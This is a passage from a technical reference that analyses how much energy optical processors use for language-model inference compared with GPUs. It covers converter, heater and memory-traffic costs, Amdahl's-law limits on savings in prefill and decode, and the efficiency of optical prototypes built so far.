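For a single token, the optical processor uses about twice as much energy as the electronic chip. Both have to fetch every weight from memory, but the optical processor must also convert each one to an analog signal. The two break even at about 34 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, the optical processor uses 16 times less energy, or 180 times less if the weights never have to move. The same hardware can be less energy-efficient than a GPU or far more efficient, depending on weight reuse, which is high in prefill and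 often low in decode.

The 300 fJ figure is much lower than the 2 pJ per MAC of an H100 with its server, but the optical totals leave out host processors, power supplies and cooling, while the 2 pJ figure includes the rest of the server. Neither figure covers the electricity use of a whole facility.

### Shot noise and the light per operation

The light in the table needs so little energy because of how random errors behave in a sum. Photons in a laser beam arrive at random moments, so even a perfectly steady beam gives a slightly different count each time, a variation called shot noise. If a detector receives N photons on average, the count typically varies by the square root of N, which is 10% of the count for 100 photons and 1% for 10,000.

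A detector in an optical processor measures the sum of d products, and the precision of the sum depends only on the total number of photons that arrive. If d doubles, each product can use half as many photons and the sum will be just as precise. The optical energy per MAC can therefore fall as 1/d.

Anderson and colleagues tested this rule in simulations of language models with widths from 192 to 1,536. The number of photons per MAC needed to match an 8-bit digital model fell almost exactly as 1/d. Their energy estimate starts from 1,500 photons per MAC at a width of 192, or 288,000 photons per output. At a width of 12,288, the same number per output works out to about 23 photons per MAC. This extrapolates well beyond the simulated models, but light would remain a small part of the total energy even if the number of photons per MAC stopped falling at a width of 1,536.

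In *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2019) used simulations to find the least light with which a network could still recognize handwritten digits. A network with 100 neurons in each inner layer needed 0.5 to 1 attojoule per MAC. One with 1,000 neurons needed 0.05 to 0.1 attojoules, or at most about one photon per multiplication. They estimated that the electronics use a few picojoules per neuron. Divided among a neuron's 1,000 inputs, that is a few femtojoules per MAC, tens of thousands of times the energy of the light.

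Much of the light on a chip does not reach the detector, although the 1/d rule assumes that it does. *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues at IBM Research and two German universities, 2025) models three common chip designs. One is a crossbar, a grid that divides each input among all outputs and loses more light when it combines the beams. In a grid with N rows and N columns, only 1/N² of an input's light reaches a given output, or one part in 10,000 at N = 100. Total laser power then grows as N^2.5, faster than the number of multiplications, so beyond a certain size a larger crossbar is less efficient.

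Another design sends light through a chain of up to N + 1 tunable splitters, called Mach-Zehnder interferometers. Each splitter loses a few percent of the light. With the losses assumed in the study, a chain for N = 100 weakens the light by a factor of about 200 if heaters tune the splitters, or about 1,000 if a slightly less transparent material tunes them (both figures calculated for this reference). Free-space optics, in which beams cross open space between lenses and panels, can handle larger matrices, although Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues consider them harder to manufacture at scale.

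### The case for savings of 100 to 8,000 times

Anderson and colleagues make the strongest case for large savings. They estimate that an optical processor would use about 140 times less energy than an A100 to run MT-NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters and a width of 20,480. For a hypothetical future model with 4 quadrillion parameters and a width of 655,360, the estimated advantage is about 8,500-fold. The wider model gains more because more MACs share each conversion.

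The estimate for GPT-3 is a factor of about 80, less than half of the 180 in the example above. The difference comes largely from attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. Attention multiplies two sets of newly computed numbers, so the processor has to load both instead of keeping fixed weights in place.

The estimates also assume that the processor loads all other weights once and keeps them in place. Each optical array in the study holds 10 million weights and uses all of them 10 billion times per second. The largest matrix in MT-NLG would fill 168 such arrays, and all 530 billion parameters would fill 53,000 (the second figure is this reference's own calculation). With fewer arrays, the processor must swap weights and send the inputs through again for each new set. Anderson and colleagues found that some swapping is acceptable but that too much removes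 most of the energy advantage.

Their experiment tested accuracy, not energy use. It used the display of a 2016 Google phone as a light source, a liquid-crystal panel for the weights and a camera as the detector. The researchers ran about 10,000 dot products (sums of products) from a real language model one at a time, and a computer added up the camera's pixel values. The errors were small enough for the model to work, which supports the claim that optical hardware can run language models. The paper acknowledges that existing prototypes are either much slower or much smaller than the machine in the estimate, and that nobody has built one that is fast, large and efficient at once.

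The 8,500-fold figure also depends on how much power the array needs to hold its weights. The appendix assumes a liquid-crystal panel that holds 10 million weights with 2 watts, or 0.2 microwatts per weight, but elsewhere the paper gives 5.6 microwatts. According to a calculation made for this reference, the higher figure would reduce the advantage from 140 to about 110 for MT-NLG, and from 8,500 to about 500 for the giant future model.

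Electronic chips are improving too. Anderson and colleagues cite a tenfold efficiency gain every seven years and include a hypothetical future GPU that uses 10 fJ per MAC. Against that chip, the 140-fold optical advantage would shrink to about fivefold. They also consider better converters, memory that uses less energy, and 4-bit numbers. With these changes, the optical advantage over today's A100 could exceed 100,000-fold, but electronic chips would also benefit from the improved memory and shorter numbers.

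### Networks that stay in light

The optoelectronic machines described so far compute the non-linear functions electronically, so they convert numbers at every layer. An all-optical network would also compute these functions with light and convert numbers only at the beginning and the end.

Matuszewski, Prystupiuk and Opala (2023), in *The role of all-optical neural networks*, compared the minimum energy of the two approaches by counting neurons:

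optoelectronic energy = electronic cost × (input + output + hidden neurons)

all-optical energy = electronic cost × (input + output neurons) + optical cost × hidden neurons

The authors assumed 2 pJ for each neuron that needs electronics and 100 aJ for each neuron that works with light alone, and they added the energy needed to fetch the input data. For a generative model with 100 million hidden neurons (those between the first and last layers) and only 1,000 inputs and outputs, they estimated 1 pJ per operation for electronic hardware, 1 fJ for an optoelectronic machine and 100 zJ for an all-optical one. Moving from optoelectronic to all-optical hardware would therefore cut the energy per operation 10,000-fold. In a small network with 1,000 hidden neurons, the same change would reduce it only from 7 fJ to 6 fJ.

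These numbers describe what physics may allow rather than a machine anyone can build now. Photons barely affect one another, so the non-linear step needs special materials, and the 100 aJ figure assumes these work well. Errors also build up from layer to layer. Matuszewski and colleagues simulated networks with one or two hidden layers that recognized handwritten digits, while GPT-3 has 96 layers. Their formula also has no term for attention, which requires a language model to store keys and values for earlier tokens. Without an optical memory, the model would have to convert these to electronic form and back.

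### What circuit studies find

Circuit measurements give much smaller savings. Chaudhury, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Monolithic Silicon‐Photonics Sign‐Sign Dot‐Product Circuits*, built a chip that combines optical and electronic parts on one piece of silicon. It performs one multiplication at a time, on numbers of two or three bits, 2 billion times per second. It draws 19.8 mW in total:

| Part | Power |
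|---|---|
| Photodetector and amplifier | 6 mW |
| ADC | 5 mW |
| Heaters | 5 mW |
| Fast DAC for the input | 3 mW |
| Laser light | 0.7 mW |
| Slow DAC for the weight | 0.1 mW |

The electronic circuits take 71% of the power, and each MAC costs 9.9 pJ, about five times as much as on an H100 with its server. The researchers then projected the power of a larger chip with d rows and d columns of weights as

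P = 19.7d + 0.1d² milliwatts.

The first term covers parts that serve a whole row or column, such as the fast converters. The second covers the slow DACs, one for each weight. At d = 256, the formula gives 11.6 watts and 88 fJ per MAC, which the researchers describe as about 13 times more efficient than Google's AI chips. Electronics would still use 87% of the power.

Making the chip larger lowers the energy per MAC only down to a limit. Dividing the power formula by the number of MACs per second (d² × 2 billion) gives 9,850/d + 50 fJ per MAC (calculated for this reference). The first term falls as 1/d, as Anderson and colleagues expect, but the 50 fJ for the slow DACs remains at any size. That is about a sixth of their figure for an A100, so by that comparison a chip of this design could cut the energy per MAC by at most a factor of about six. The formula may underestimate the power, because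 it counts heater power once per row, although each weight has its own temperature-controlled element.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues reach similar results by modeling the converters, amplifiers, lasers and weights together. Their best design, which uses tiny ring-shaped waveguides as weights, reaches at most 15 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), or 133 fJ per MAC. Chips built from Mach-Zehnder interferometers reach at most 10 TOPS/W, and crossbars at most 0.4 TOPS/W. An H100 with its server reaches about 1 TOPS/W on 16-bit numbers. The optical designs use 8-bit inputs and weights of only about 4 bits, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between these figures.

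These limits apply to the kinds of optical chips studied, and most of the ring and crossbar designs cannot grow much beyond 100 rows and columns. The limits do not rule out the very large free-space arrays that Anderson and colleagues envision. But they show that using existing components does not guarantee a 100-fold energy saving, because losses and the energy needed to hold weights grow with the array.

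Even a very efficient optical chip needs memory. In *Architecture-Level Modeling of Photonic Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, Andrulis, Chaudhry and colleagues (2024) modeled Albireo, a published design for an optical image-recognition processor. Albireo's original energy estimate had left out the main memory. With cautious assumptions about future optical parts, memory accounted for little of the total energy use. With optimistic assumptions it accounted for 75%, because everything else had become so efficient. Eliminating the energy used by the optics and converters would then save only another quarter.

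Processing several images at once and keeping intermediate results on the chip cut the optimistic design's energy use by two thirds. In a separate test, using each converted value more times cut the converters' energy use by 42% and the whole accelerator's, excluding main memory, by 31%. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes from such models that conversion and memory traffic can dominate energy use even when the optical computation is highly efficient.

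### Lasers, heaters and bias circuits

Some parts of an optical processor draw power whether or not it is computing. Lasers usually stay on, and *SKYLIGHT* assumes that only 20% of their electricity becomes light. Many designs also use a heater to hold each weight, because warming a waveguide changes how light travels through it. The weight is lost if the heater switches off.

Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume that a ring's heater draws 2 mW and an interferometer's draws 25 mW. The heater's energy per MAC is its power divided by the number of times per second that the processor uses the weight. A 2 mW heater therefore adds 200 fJ per MAC at 10 billion uses per second and 2 pJ at 1 billion. An H100 with its server uses 2 pJ per MAC in total.

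Every adjustable weight also needs a control voltage, and a matrix with N rows and N columns has N² weights. *A 128-Channel 0.2–8.2 V Calibrated DAC IC* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that supplies 128 such voltages and drew 0.85 watts, or 6.64 mW per voltage, while driving resistors that stood in for heaters. A matrix of 128 by 128 weights would need 128 of these chips and about 109 watts. For the 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in the earlier example, the control voltages alone would take about 1 MW (both figures calculated for this reference). The test used constantly changing voltages, and a circuit that only holds weights steady might draw a different amount, but nobody could build a low-power machine for large language models this way.

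The photonic convolutional network mentioned earlier shows how constant power affects a complete design. Its optical chip draws 10.83 watts, which better-insulated heaters would cut to 5.36 watts. The paper describes the resulting 36.5 pJ per MAC as 220 to 330 times better than leading Nvidia GPUs. But an H100 running at full speed uses about 2 pJ per MAC, including its server, so on large workloads the optical chip would use about 18 times as much energy per MAC. The paper's estimate also leaves out 3.3 watts for converters and the laser.

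Phase-change materials could remove the need for heaters. They keep their state without power, as a rewritable DVD does, and use energy only when the processor changes a weight. But they absorb more light than heated waveguides, and the technology is less mature. Liquid-crystal panels need very little power per weight, but Hamerly and colleagues note that such systems cannot change their weights quickly. Both options therefore suit a processor that keeps the same model for a long time.

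Constant power adds more energy per operation when the processor is partly idle. In the MT-NLG estimate, 53,000 liquid-crystal arrays would draw about 106 kilowatts to hold 530 billion weights. At full speed they would perform about 10^22 operations per second, so this power would add very little energy to each operation. At 10^20 operations per second, the highest rate limit among the proposed agreements, it would add 2 fJ per MAC and cut the energy saving from 140-fold to about 70-fold. If each weight had a 2 mW heater instead, the heaters would draw about 1 gigawatt, even while the processor waited for data.

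## How memory traffic limits the saving in language-model inference

In a language model, an optical processor mainly takes over the multiplication by weights. The energy used for everything else, such as reading memory and running host computers, limits the total saving, however efficient the optics become.

### The limit on total savings

Suppose a share f of a machine's energy goes to work that optics makes s times cheaper, and everything else costs the same as before. The energy that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

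(1 − f) + f/s.

The saving factor r is the energy the ordinary machine needs divided by the energy the optical machine needs for the same work:

r = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. Even if the optical work uses no energy, r can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

| Share of energy that optics takes over (f) | r if that work becomes 10 times cheaper | r if it becomes 100 times cheaper | r if it becomes free |
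|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

With f = 0.5, no optical device can save more than a factor of 2. A tenfold saving requires an f of at least 0.9, and slightly more for any real device. The hundredfold savings that some studies predict for matrix multiplication would carry over to a whole machine only if almost all its energy went to that operation.

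### Reading a weight and using it

Most of this memory traffic goes to and from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips beside an AI processor. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses H100 figures of 11.68 pJ for each bit read from HBM and 0.52 pJ for each floating-point operation. Reading a 16-bit weight therefore takes 187 pJ, while using it for one token takes about 1 pJ. The chip has to use each weight it reads for about 180 tokens before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the reading.

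In prefill, a prompt of 4,000 tokens provides 4,000 uses. In decode, the number of uses equals the batch size, which is the number of requests the machine handles together. Niu, Sencer and colleagues (2026), in *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode*, count the data that decode reads as

bytes per new token = weight bytes ÷ batch size + cache bytes per earlier token × number of earlier tokens.

Their measurements of memory traffic on two generations of Nvidia chips matched this count to within about 0.5%. A larger batch shrinks only the weight term, because each request has its own KV cache.

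The next table, calculated for this reference, applies the H100 energy figures to LLaMA-3 70B, using the weight and cache sizes from Patel and Singh. The last column assumes that optical multiplication by the weights uses no energy and that electronics handle attention.

| Joules per token | Reading weights | Reading the cache | Multiplying by weights | Attention arithmetic | Highest possible r |
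|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 4,000-token prompt | 0.003 | about 0 | 0.073 | 0.003 | 13 |
| Decode, 1 request, 4,000 earlier tokens | 13.1 | 0.12 | 0.073 | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| Decode, 32 requests, 4,000 earlier tokens | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.073 | 0.006 | 1.14 |
| Decode, 32 requests, 128,000 earlier tokens | 0.41 | 4.0 | 0.073 | 0.18 | 1.02 |

If multiplication used no energy, prefill would use less than a tenth as much energy, but decode would use almost as much as before. When each request has a context of 128,000 tokens, the key-value caches for a batch of four or more requests hold more data than the model's weights.

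The overall saving depends on the mix of the two phases. For a request with a 4,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, in a batch of 32, each phase uses about 300 joules. Multiplication by weights accounts for 53% of the total, so r can be at most 2.1. If optics handled only prefill, the use that Lumai's Burr has in mind, the limit would be 1.9. A request with a 500-token prompt and a 4,000-token answer is closer to how a reasoning model works. For that request, optics could save at most about 14% of the energy even if it handled both phases, which limits r to about 1.17.

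Published energy measurements also depend on the mix of prefill and decode. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that decode dominated energy use on an A100 and that prefill contributed negligibly. But *TokenPowerBench* (2025) notes that longer prompts raise prefill's share. A cluster that mostly processes documents and generates short answers would gain far more from optics than one that generates long chains of reasoning.

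### Energy shares in working GPUs

The calculation above leaves out much of a GPU's power use, such as moving data across the chip and the static power it draws even when idle. *RPU* (Adiletta, Wei and Brooks, 2026) measured four H100s running a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 requests at a time. The chips drew 90% of their rated power in prefill and 34% in decode. In separate tests of matrix multiplication, the chips used about 1 pJ per operation when arithmetic was the bottleneck, and 10 to 1,000 times more with small batches.

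Arithmetic takes about 0.52 pJ, which is only about half the energy the GPU uses even under good conditions. Some of the other half goes to carrying numbers to the arithmetic units. Optics would replace that part too, but would need its own converters and lasers. The rest of that half would remain. The value of f in prefill is therefore uncertain. It could be as low as 0.5, which would limit r to 2, or it could be above 0.9.

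The evidence for a low f is much stronger in decode. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AMMA*, ran the attention part of Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, on an H100 with a single long request. The chip drew 693 watts, almost its full rating, while using less than 5% of its arithmetic capacity. They measured the total power and used a model to estimate that 125 watts was static power, HBM took less than 200 watts, and about 370 watts went to the on-chip network, caches and control circuits.

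This result seems to differ from the 34% that Adiletta and colleagues measured because the two tests kept the memory busy to different degrees. Yu and colleagues used over 90% of the H100's memory bandwidth, compared with 32% in the other test. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. It drew 147 to 292 watts for single requests or short answers, and approached its 700-watt rating when a large batch produced long answers.

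Ma and colleagues found that raising the batch size from 1 to 32 on ordinary GPUs cut energy per token more than 20-fold for models with about 4 billion parameters. One reason is that a GPU's power rises slowly with its workload. *The 1/W Law* (2026) models the H100's draw as rising from about 300 watts for small batches and leveling off at about 600. Niu and colleagues found that memory traffic alone predicted energy use poorly, with errors of up to 35%. Adding a term for the time each token took reduced the largest error to 2.1%. Optics can reduce this time-related energy only by making the whole machine finish sooner, which it can't do while the machine is waiting for memory.

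GPUs also waste some arithmetic in decode, which gives optics slightly more to save. They process numbers in fixed-size blocks and pad small batches with zeros to fill them. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) found that an A100 could perform up to 64 times as many operations as needed. This padding and the data movement it caused took up to 20.5% of the energy above static power. If optics eliminated all of that energy use, r could rise to about 1.25.

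A server also uses energy outside its GPUs. *TokenPowerBench* reports that GPUs use over 60% of a server's energy. If they used exactly 60% and the rest stayed the same, replacing them with accelerators that used no energy would cut the server's total by a factor of only 2.5. This limit is less firm than the others because a host computer serving a faster accelerator could use less energy per token.

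### Simulated savings in prefill

*LightCode* (Tomich, Zhong and Englund, 2025) simulated prefill on a system that can send each operation to either a GPU or an optical unit. Optics cut energy use by up to 50%, or r = 2, on GPT-2 and Llama-7B. The simulation assumed 0.04 pJ per MAC for the optical unit and 0.07 pJ for the GPU. An H100 uses far more, roughly 1 pJ, so the study may underestimate what optics could save. With 400 tokens, the optical units used 0.107 of Llama-7B's 0.221 joules, so even if they used no energy, the total would fall only by another factor of 1.9.

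Efficiency claims can also leave out the power used by memory. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (Na, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a chip that would run GPT-3 at 74 TOPS/W, drawing 172 watts. Both figures exclude the chip's eight HBM stacks. Reading 5.12 terabytes per second from them at 3.4 pJ per bit would add about 139 watts and lower the efficiency to about 40 TOPS/W (calculated for this reference). The design also processes 2,048 tokens with each set of weights. Prefill easily provides that many, but decode would need 2,048 simultaneous requests.

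### OptiDecode

*Rethinking KV Caching for LLM Decode* (Bagchi, Pietrak and colleagues, November 2026) describes OptiDecode, a design from the National University of Singapore and Lumai that reduces memory traffic. It uses optics to avoid reading half of the KV cache.

Each layer of a model computes both the keys and the values for a token from one list of input numbers. In models with the original form of attention, the keys and values together are twice as long as that list. OptiDecode stores the list instead and recomputes the keys and values whenever it needs them. A GPU could not do this fast enough. For OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip can fetch one token's inputs in 1.54 nanoseconds but would need 121 nanoseconds to recompute the keys and values.

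The recomputation suits optics because every earlier token passes through the same weights. With 32,000 earlier tokens, the machine uses each weight 32,000 times per load, so this part of decode has as much weight reuse as prefill. The weights sit in arrays of tiny mirrors, called tiles, which each hold 2,048 by 2,048 weights and accept 8 billion input lists per second. Computing the keys and values for one layer of OPT-175B takes 72 tiles. Six sets of input converters serve all the tiles in turn, and digital circuits beside the detectors compute the attention. While one layer runs, a second set of mirrors loads the weights for the next.

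In simulations, OptiDecode handled attention 1.92 to 1.99 times as fast as an ideal GPU with the same memory bandwidth, for models with at least 30 billion parameters and 32,000 earlier tokens. The maximum speedup is 2, because the design halves the data the machine must read. The energy savings are smaller. The table gives energy use in microjoules per earlier token per layer when OPT-175B produces one new token for a single request.

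| GPU | GPU energy | OptiDecode energy at the same memory bandwidth | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra, from rated power | 4.30 | 3.31 | 1.30 |
| H200, from rated power | 3.58 | 3.37 | 1.06 |
| A100, from rated power | 4.82 | 3.66 | 1.32 |
| B200, measured | 5.85 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| H200, measured | 5.76 | 3.37 | 1.71 |
| A100, measured | 5.84 | 3.68 | 1.59 |

Over 96 layers and 32,000 earlier tokens, 3.31 microjoules adds up to about 10 joules per new token, compared with 18 joules on the measured B200 (calculated for this reference).

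The estimates based on rated power multiply that power by the shortest time in which the GPU could read the cache. The measured values include the delays of real software, which the OptiDecode model leaves out. Comparing a modeled machine with a measured one therefore exaggerates the modeled machine's advantage. The real advantage is probably closer to the figures in the upper half of the table, where the saving against the H200 is only 6%.

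Most of OptiDecode's energy goes to converting signals:

| Part | Share of OptiDecode's energy |
|---|---|
| Converters and receiver amplifiers | 67% (ADCs alone 42%) |
| On-chip memory | 15% |
| HBM | 10% |
| Laser | 2.7% |
| Loading weights onto the mirrors | 1.2% |

The design uses less energy for memory, but its converters use up much of the saving. If the converters and amplifiers used no energy, the total would fall to 1.1 microjoules and r would be about 3.9 against the rated-power estimate for Blackwell Ultra.

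The energy attributed to HBM may be too low. It equals 3.4 pJ per bit, which covers the memory chips but not the movement of data across the processor. At the H100's 11.68 pJ per bit, OptiDecode's total would be about 4.1 microjoules, close to Blackwell Ultra's 4.30. This adjustment counts some energy twice, because the entry for on-chip memory already includes part of that movement.

OptiDecode also models only attention during decode. The rest of each layer stays on a GPU, which still has to read the weights for that part. Bagchi and colleagues give no energy figure for a whole model, and they estimate that a complete layer would run only 1.18 times as fast as on an ideal GPU when serving a single request. The machine has not been built, and they describe the tile size as a design target rather than the specification of a commercial device.

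Newer models benefit less or not at all. Most now use grouped-query attention, in which several parts of the attention calculation share the same keys and values. In LLaMA-3 70B, each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token as keys and values, but its input has 8,192. Storing the inputs instead would make the machine read four times as much data, whereas without sharing it would read half as much (calculated for this reference). Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that sharing keys and values reduces the benefit of their method.

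### Optical links to other chips and to memory

Moving data between chips uses little of the energy in inference, so optical links can save little there. When eight GPUs share LLaMA-3 70B, they exchange about 37 megabytes for each new token, which takes 2 millijoules at the 8 pJ per bit that Karfakis and colleagues use for links between GPUs. That is 0.4% of the 0.61 joules per token in the earlier example with 32 requests (both figures calculated for this reference). Network equipment also draws power when it carries no data, so its share of a facility's electricity is larger than 0.4%.

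Ding and Diep (2025), of the optical-link company Celestial AI, describe Photonic Fabric, a system that connects up to 16 processors to 32 terabytes of shared memory. They assume 50 pJ per bit for Nvidia's electrical links and 10 pJ for optical links over similar distances. In their simulations of training, Photonic Fabric cut the energy for moving data by 60% to 90%. For a model with a trillion parameters, the energy for one type of exchange between processors fell from 1,026 to 190 kilojoules. These figures exclude the energy used for arithmetic and for reading the memory cells.

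An optical link can save even less on HBM, which already sits next to the processor. Adiletta and colleagues cite a breakdown in which 74% of HBM's energy moves data inside the memory stack, 12% activates rows of cells, and 14% sends data out through the interface. An optical interface that used no energy would save at most that 14%. Moving the memory farther away can use more energy than it saves. Ding and Diep assume 5 pJ per bit for an optical transceiver alone, ten times what the HBM interface uses.

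Shared memory can still save energy indirectly by holding more requests at once. In Ding and Diep's simulation of a 405-billion-parameter model giving long answers, eight H100s reached 13.6% of their peak arithmetic speed, compared with 49.7% with Photonic Fabric. The higher speed spreads the GPUs' static power over more tokens, although the study gives no energy figure for inference.

Optical switches save energy only in the network. Oriole Networks, a British startup, replaces the electrical switches at the core of a data center's network with optical circuits. *Oriole deploys first pure photonic AI network, claims 81% cut* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company is installing its system with AMD chips at a British government-funded laboratory. The 81% is Oriole's own figure for the cut in core network power. If the core network used 10% of a facility's electricity, that cut would save the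 facility about 8%.

### What would raise the limit

Larger batches spread the energy used to read weights over more tokens, but not the energy used to read caches. For LLaMA-3 70B with 4,000 earlier tokens per request, even an infinitely large batch would raise the limit on r only from 1.14 to 1.6 (calculated for this reference). Faster arithmetic can make larger batches practical. Karfakis and colleagues modeled a cluster that had to give each user at least 15 tokens per second. Doubling its arithmetic speed saved at most 6% of decode energy at the original batch size, but 31% after they chose a better configuration. An optical processor could provide a similar benefit through speed alone. The owner of a hidden cluster who didn't need to serve users quickly could use large batches anyway, on GPUs as well as on optical machines.

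Keeping the weights in the optics would save more energy, because the machine would no longer read them from HBM. In the example with 32 requests and 4,000 earlier tokens, the limit rises from 1.14 to 4.8. For a single request, it rises to about 100. With 32 requests and 128,000 earlier tokens, it is still only 1.1, because the caches use most of the energy. Holding all 70 billion weights would take about 16,700 tiles of OptiDecode's size (all figures here were calculated for this reference).

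Electronic chips can also keep weights in place. Chips from Cerebras and Groq, for example, store the weights in fast memory on the processor itself. According to Adiletta and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter model then needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or hundreds of Groq's processors.

Smaller caches would raise the limit further. Multi-head latent attention, introduced by DeepSeek, stores a compressed version of the keys and values. In one model Ma and colleagues tested, this reduced the cache from 2,048 to 576 numbers per token and layer. The same reduction in LLaMA-3 70B would raise the limit for a very large batch from 1.6 to about 2.8, ignoring the extra arithmetic for decompression. Ma and colleagues also tested models that replace most attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary, and these used up to 2.6 times less energy on long answers. Such models save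 energy on GPUs too, so a higher r would be relative to a GPU that already needs less power.

If an optical memory stored the cache and delivered it as light, it could eliminate the remaining energy use from HBM reads and converters. It would have to hold about 43 gigabytes for each LLaMA-3 70B request at 128,000 tokens and add new entries with every token. The optical weight storage in current designs is better suited to numbers that rarely change.

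Electronic designs that focus on memory may cut decode energy sooner than optical processors. Yu and colleagues propose replacing the GPU's main processors with more HBM stacks, each with a small processor at its base. In their simulations, an H100 used 6.9 times as much energy as this design for attention over long texts. Adiletta and colleagues simulated a system with smaller, more efficient memory stacks, which achieved up to 18.6 times the throughput of H100s at the same rated power. Both savings are larger than OptiDecode's, so a hidden cluster built for decode might need much less power even without optical processors.

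## What optical machines built so far consume

Several optical processors already run neural networks, so the estimates can be checked against working hardware. The best documented one does less work per watt than an H100. The much higher figures that researchers and companies quote are mostly calculations from component data, or forecasts for machines nobody has built.

How an optical machine compares with a GPU depends on which of the GPU's ratings is used. On 16-bit numbers, an H100 reaches 1.4 TOPS/W for the chip alone, or about 1 TOPS/W with its share of a server. On 8-bit numbers, the chip is twice as fast and reaches 2.8 TOPS/W. *Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor* (Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2026) gives 5.65 TOPS/W for the H200, whose arithmetic is as fast as the H100's. That rating uses an Nvidia figure that assumes sparsity,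 so it counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. An optical machine rated at 3 TOPS/W is therefore three times as efficient as an H100 by the 16-bit rating that includes the server, but about half as efficient by the rating that assumes sparsity.

### Lightmatter's processor

The American company Lightmatter described its processor in the journal *Nature* in 2025. The company's own account, *A New Kind of Computer*, describes six chips in one package, with 50 billion transistors and about a million optical components. The processor ran the image-recognition network ResNet, the early language model BERT and a network that plays Atari games, all without retraining. *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026), a review by employees of the rival company Lightelligence, reports that ResNet kept 97.8% of its normal accuracy on a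 standard set of small photographs.

Lightmatter reports 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second for 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. That is 0.82 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS/W), a figure Meyer and colleagues also use. An H100 chip does 1.7 times as many 16-bit operations per joule and 15 times as many per second. If a separate laser supplies the light and turns 20% of its electricity into light, as *SKYLIGHT* assumes, the laser draws 8 watts and the efficiency falls to 0.76 TOPS/W (calculated for this reference).

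The reported speed looks like a peak rate. The processor has four optical cores, each of which multiplies by a grid of 128 by 128 weights, so it performs 65,536 MACs per cycle. At 500 million cycles per second and two operations per MAC, that matches the reported 65.5 trillion operations per second. If Lightmatter instead counted each MAC as one operation and ran the processor at a billion cycles per second, the efficiency would double to about 1.6 TOPS/W, slightly above the H100 chip's. Neither Lightmatter's article nor the review gives the energy the processor used per image or per word.

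Dumé (2025) reported in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that two new optical chips, including Lightmatter's, match electronic ones in raw performance. They may match small accelerators, but not the chips in large AI data centers.

Lightmatter achieved this accuracy, which is impressive for an analog machine, partly by reducing the precision its converters need. The processor groups numbers into blocks, and the numbers in each block share a scale factor set by the largest of them, so the analog circuits only have to handle values within a limited range. An amplifier also strengthens each result before the ADC measures it, so the ADC can detect small differences without being more precise. Because more precise converters use more energy, both techniques also save power.

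The 78 watts exclude the rest of the server. Lightmatter's servers hold up to eight of the processors and two Intel Xeon host processors. Eight optical processors and their lasers would draw about 690 watts. If each Xeon drew 250 watts, the server would reach 0.44 TOPS/W, before counting fans and power-supply losses (calculated for this reference). An H100, counting its share of the server's power, is more than twice as efficient, so the saving factor r would be about 0.4 and the optical facility would need more power than the GPU facility.

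Lightmatter says in its article that data transfer would limit efficiency even if the arithmetic used almost no energy. It describes the processor as a look ahead, and connecting millions of chips as the problem to solve today. The company has committed itself to that problem with its optical links.

### Laboratory prototypes

Meyer and colleagues, most of them at Heidelberg University, built their optical processor into a standard server rack. The processor's chip multiplies nine inputs by 27 weights. The system recognized handwritten digits with 98.1% accuracy and objects in small color photographs with 72.0%. The researchers project that it would draw 2.5 watts in continuous use while performing 27 billion MACs per second, which gives 0.022 TOPS/W. An H100, including its server, is about 45 times as efficient.

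Even that figure is for the processor's fast, inaccurate mode. Without averaging, its accuracy on the digits is 91%. To reach 98%, the system averages four measurements of each result, which would cut the efficiency to about 0.005 TOPS/W (calculated for this reference). Most of the power goes to converters and amplifiers. A larger chip shares these among more multiplications, so it should be much more efficient. Changing the weights takes 62 milliseconds, long enough for the chip to process 62 million lists of inputs. The researchers attribute this delay to the control electronics rather than the optics.

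The estimate for FAST-ONN, a free-space machine, is higher. *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine, which uses 25 tiny lasers that each send 100 million values per second. An optical element makes nine copies of the pattern of beams, a liquid-crystal panel applies the weights, and each copy has its own detector. The machine performs 45 billion operations per second, roughly a 20,000th of an H100's speed. The optics ran one layer of a network that tells cars from other objects. In a test on handwritten digits, the system scored 93.75%, and the same network on ordinary electronics scored 95.75%.

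Liang and colleagues estimate that, with suitable electronics, the system could use 370 fJ per operation, or about 3 TOPS/W, which they call similar to a state-of-the-art GPU. This estimate includes the lasers, converters, amplifiers and panel, but it can't apply to the experiment as run. At 45 billion operations per second, 370 fJ per operation would total 17 milliwatts, but the light from the 25 lasers alone carried about 50 milliwatts (calculated for this reference). The estimate must assume a faster clock or weaker beams.

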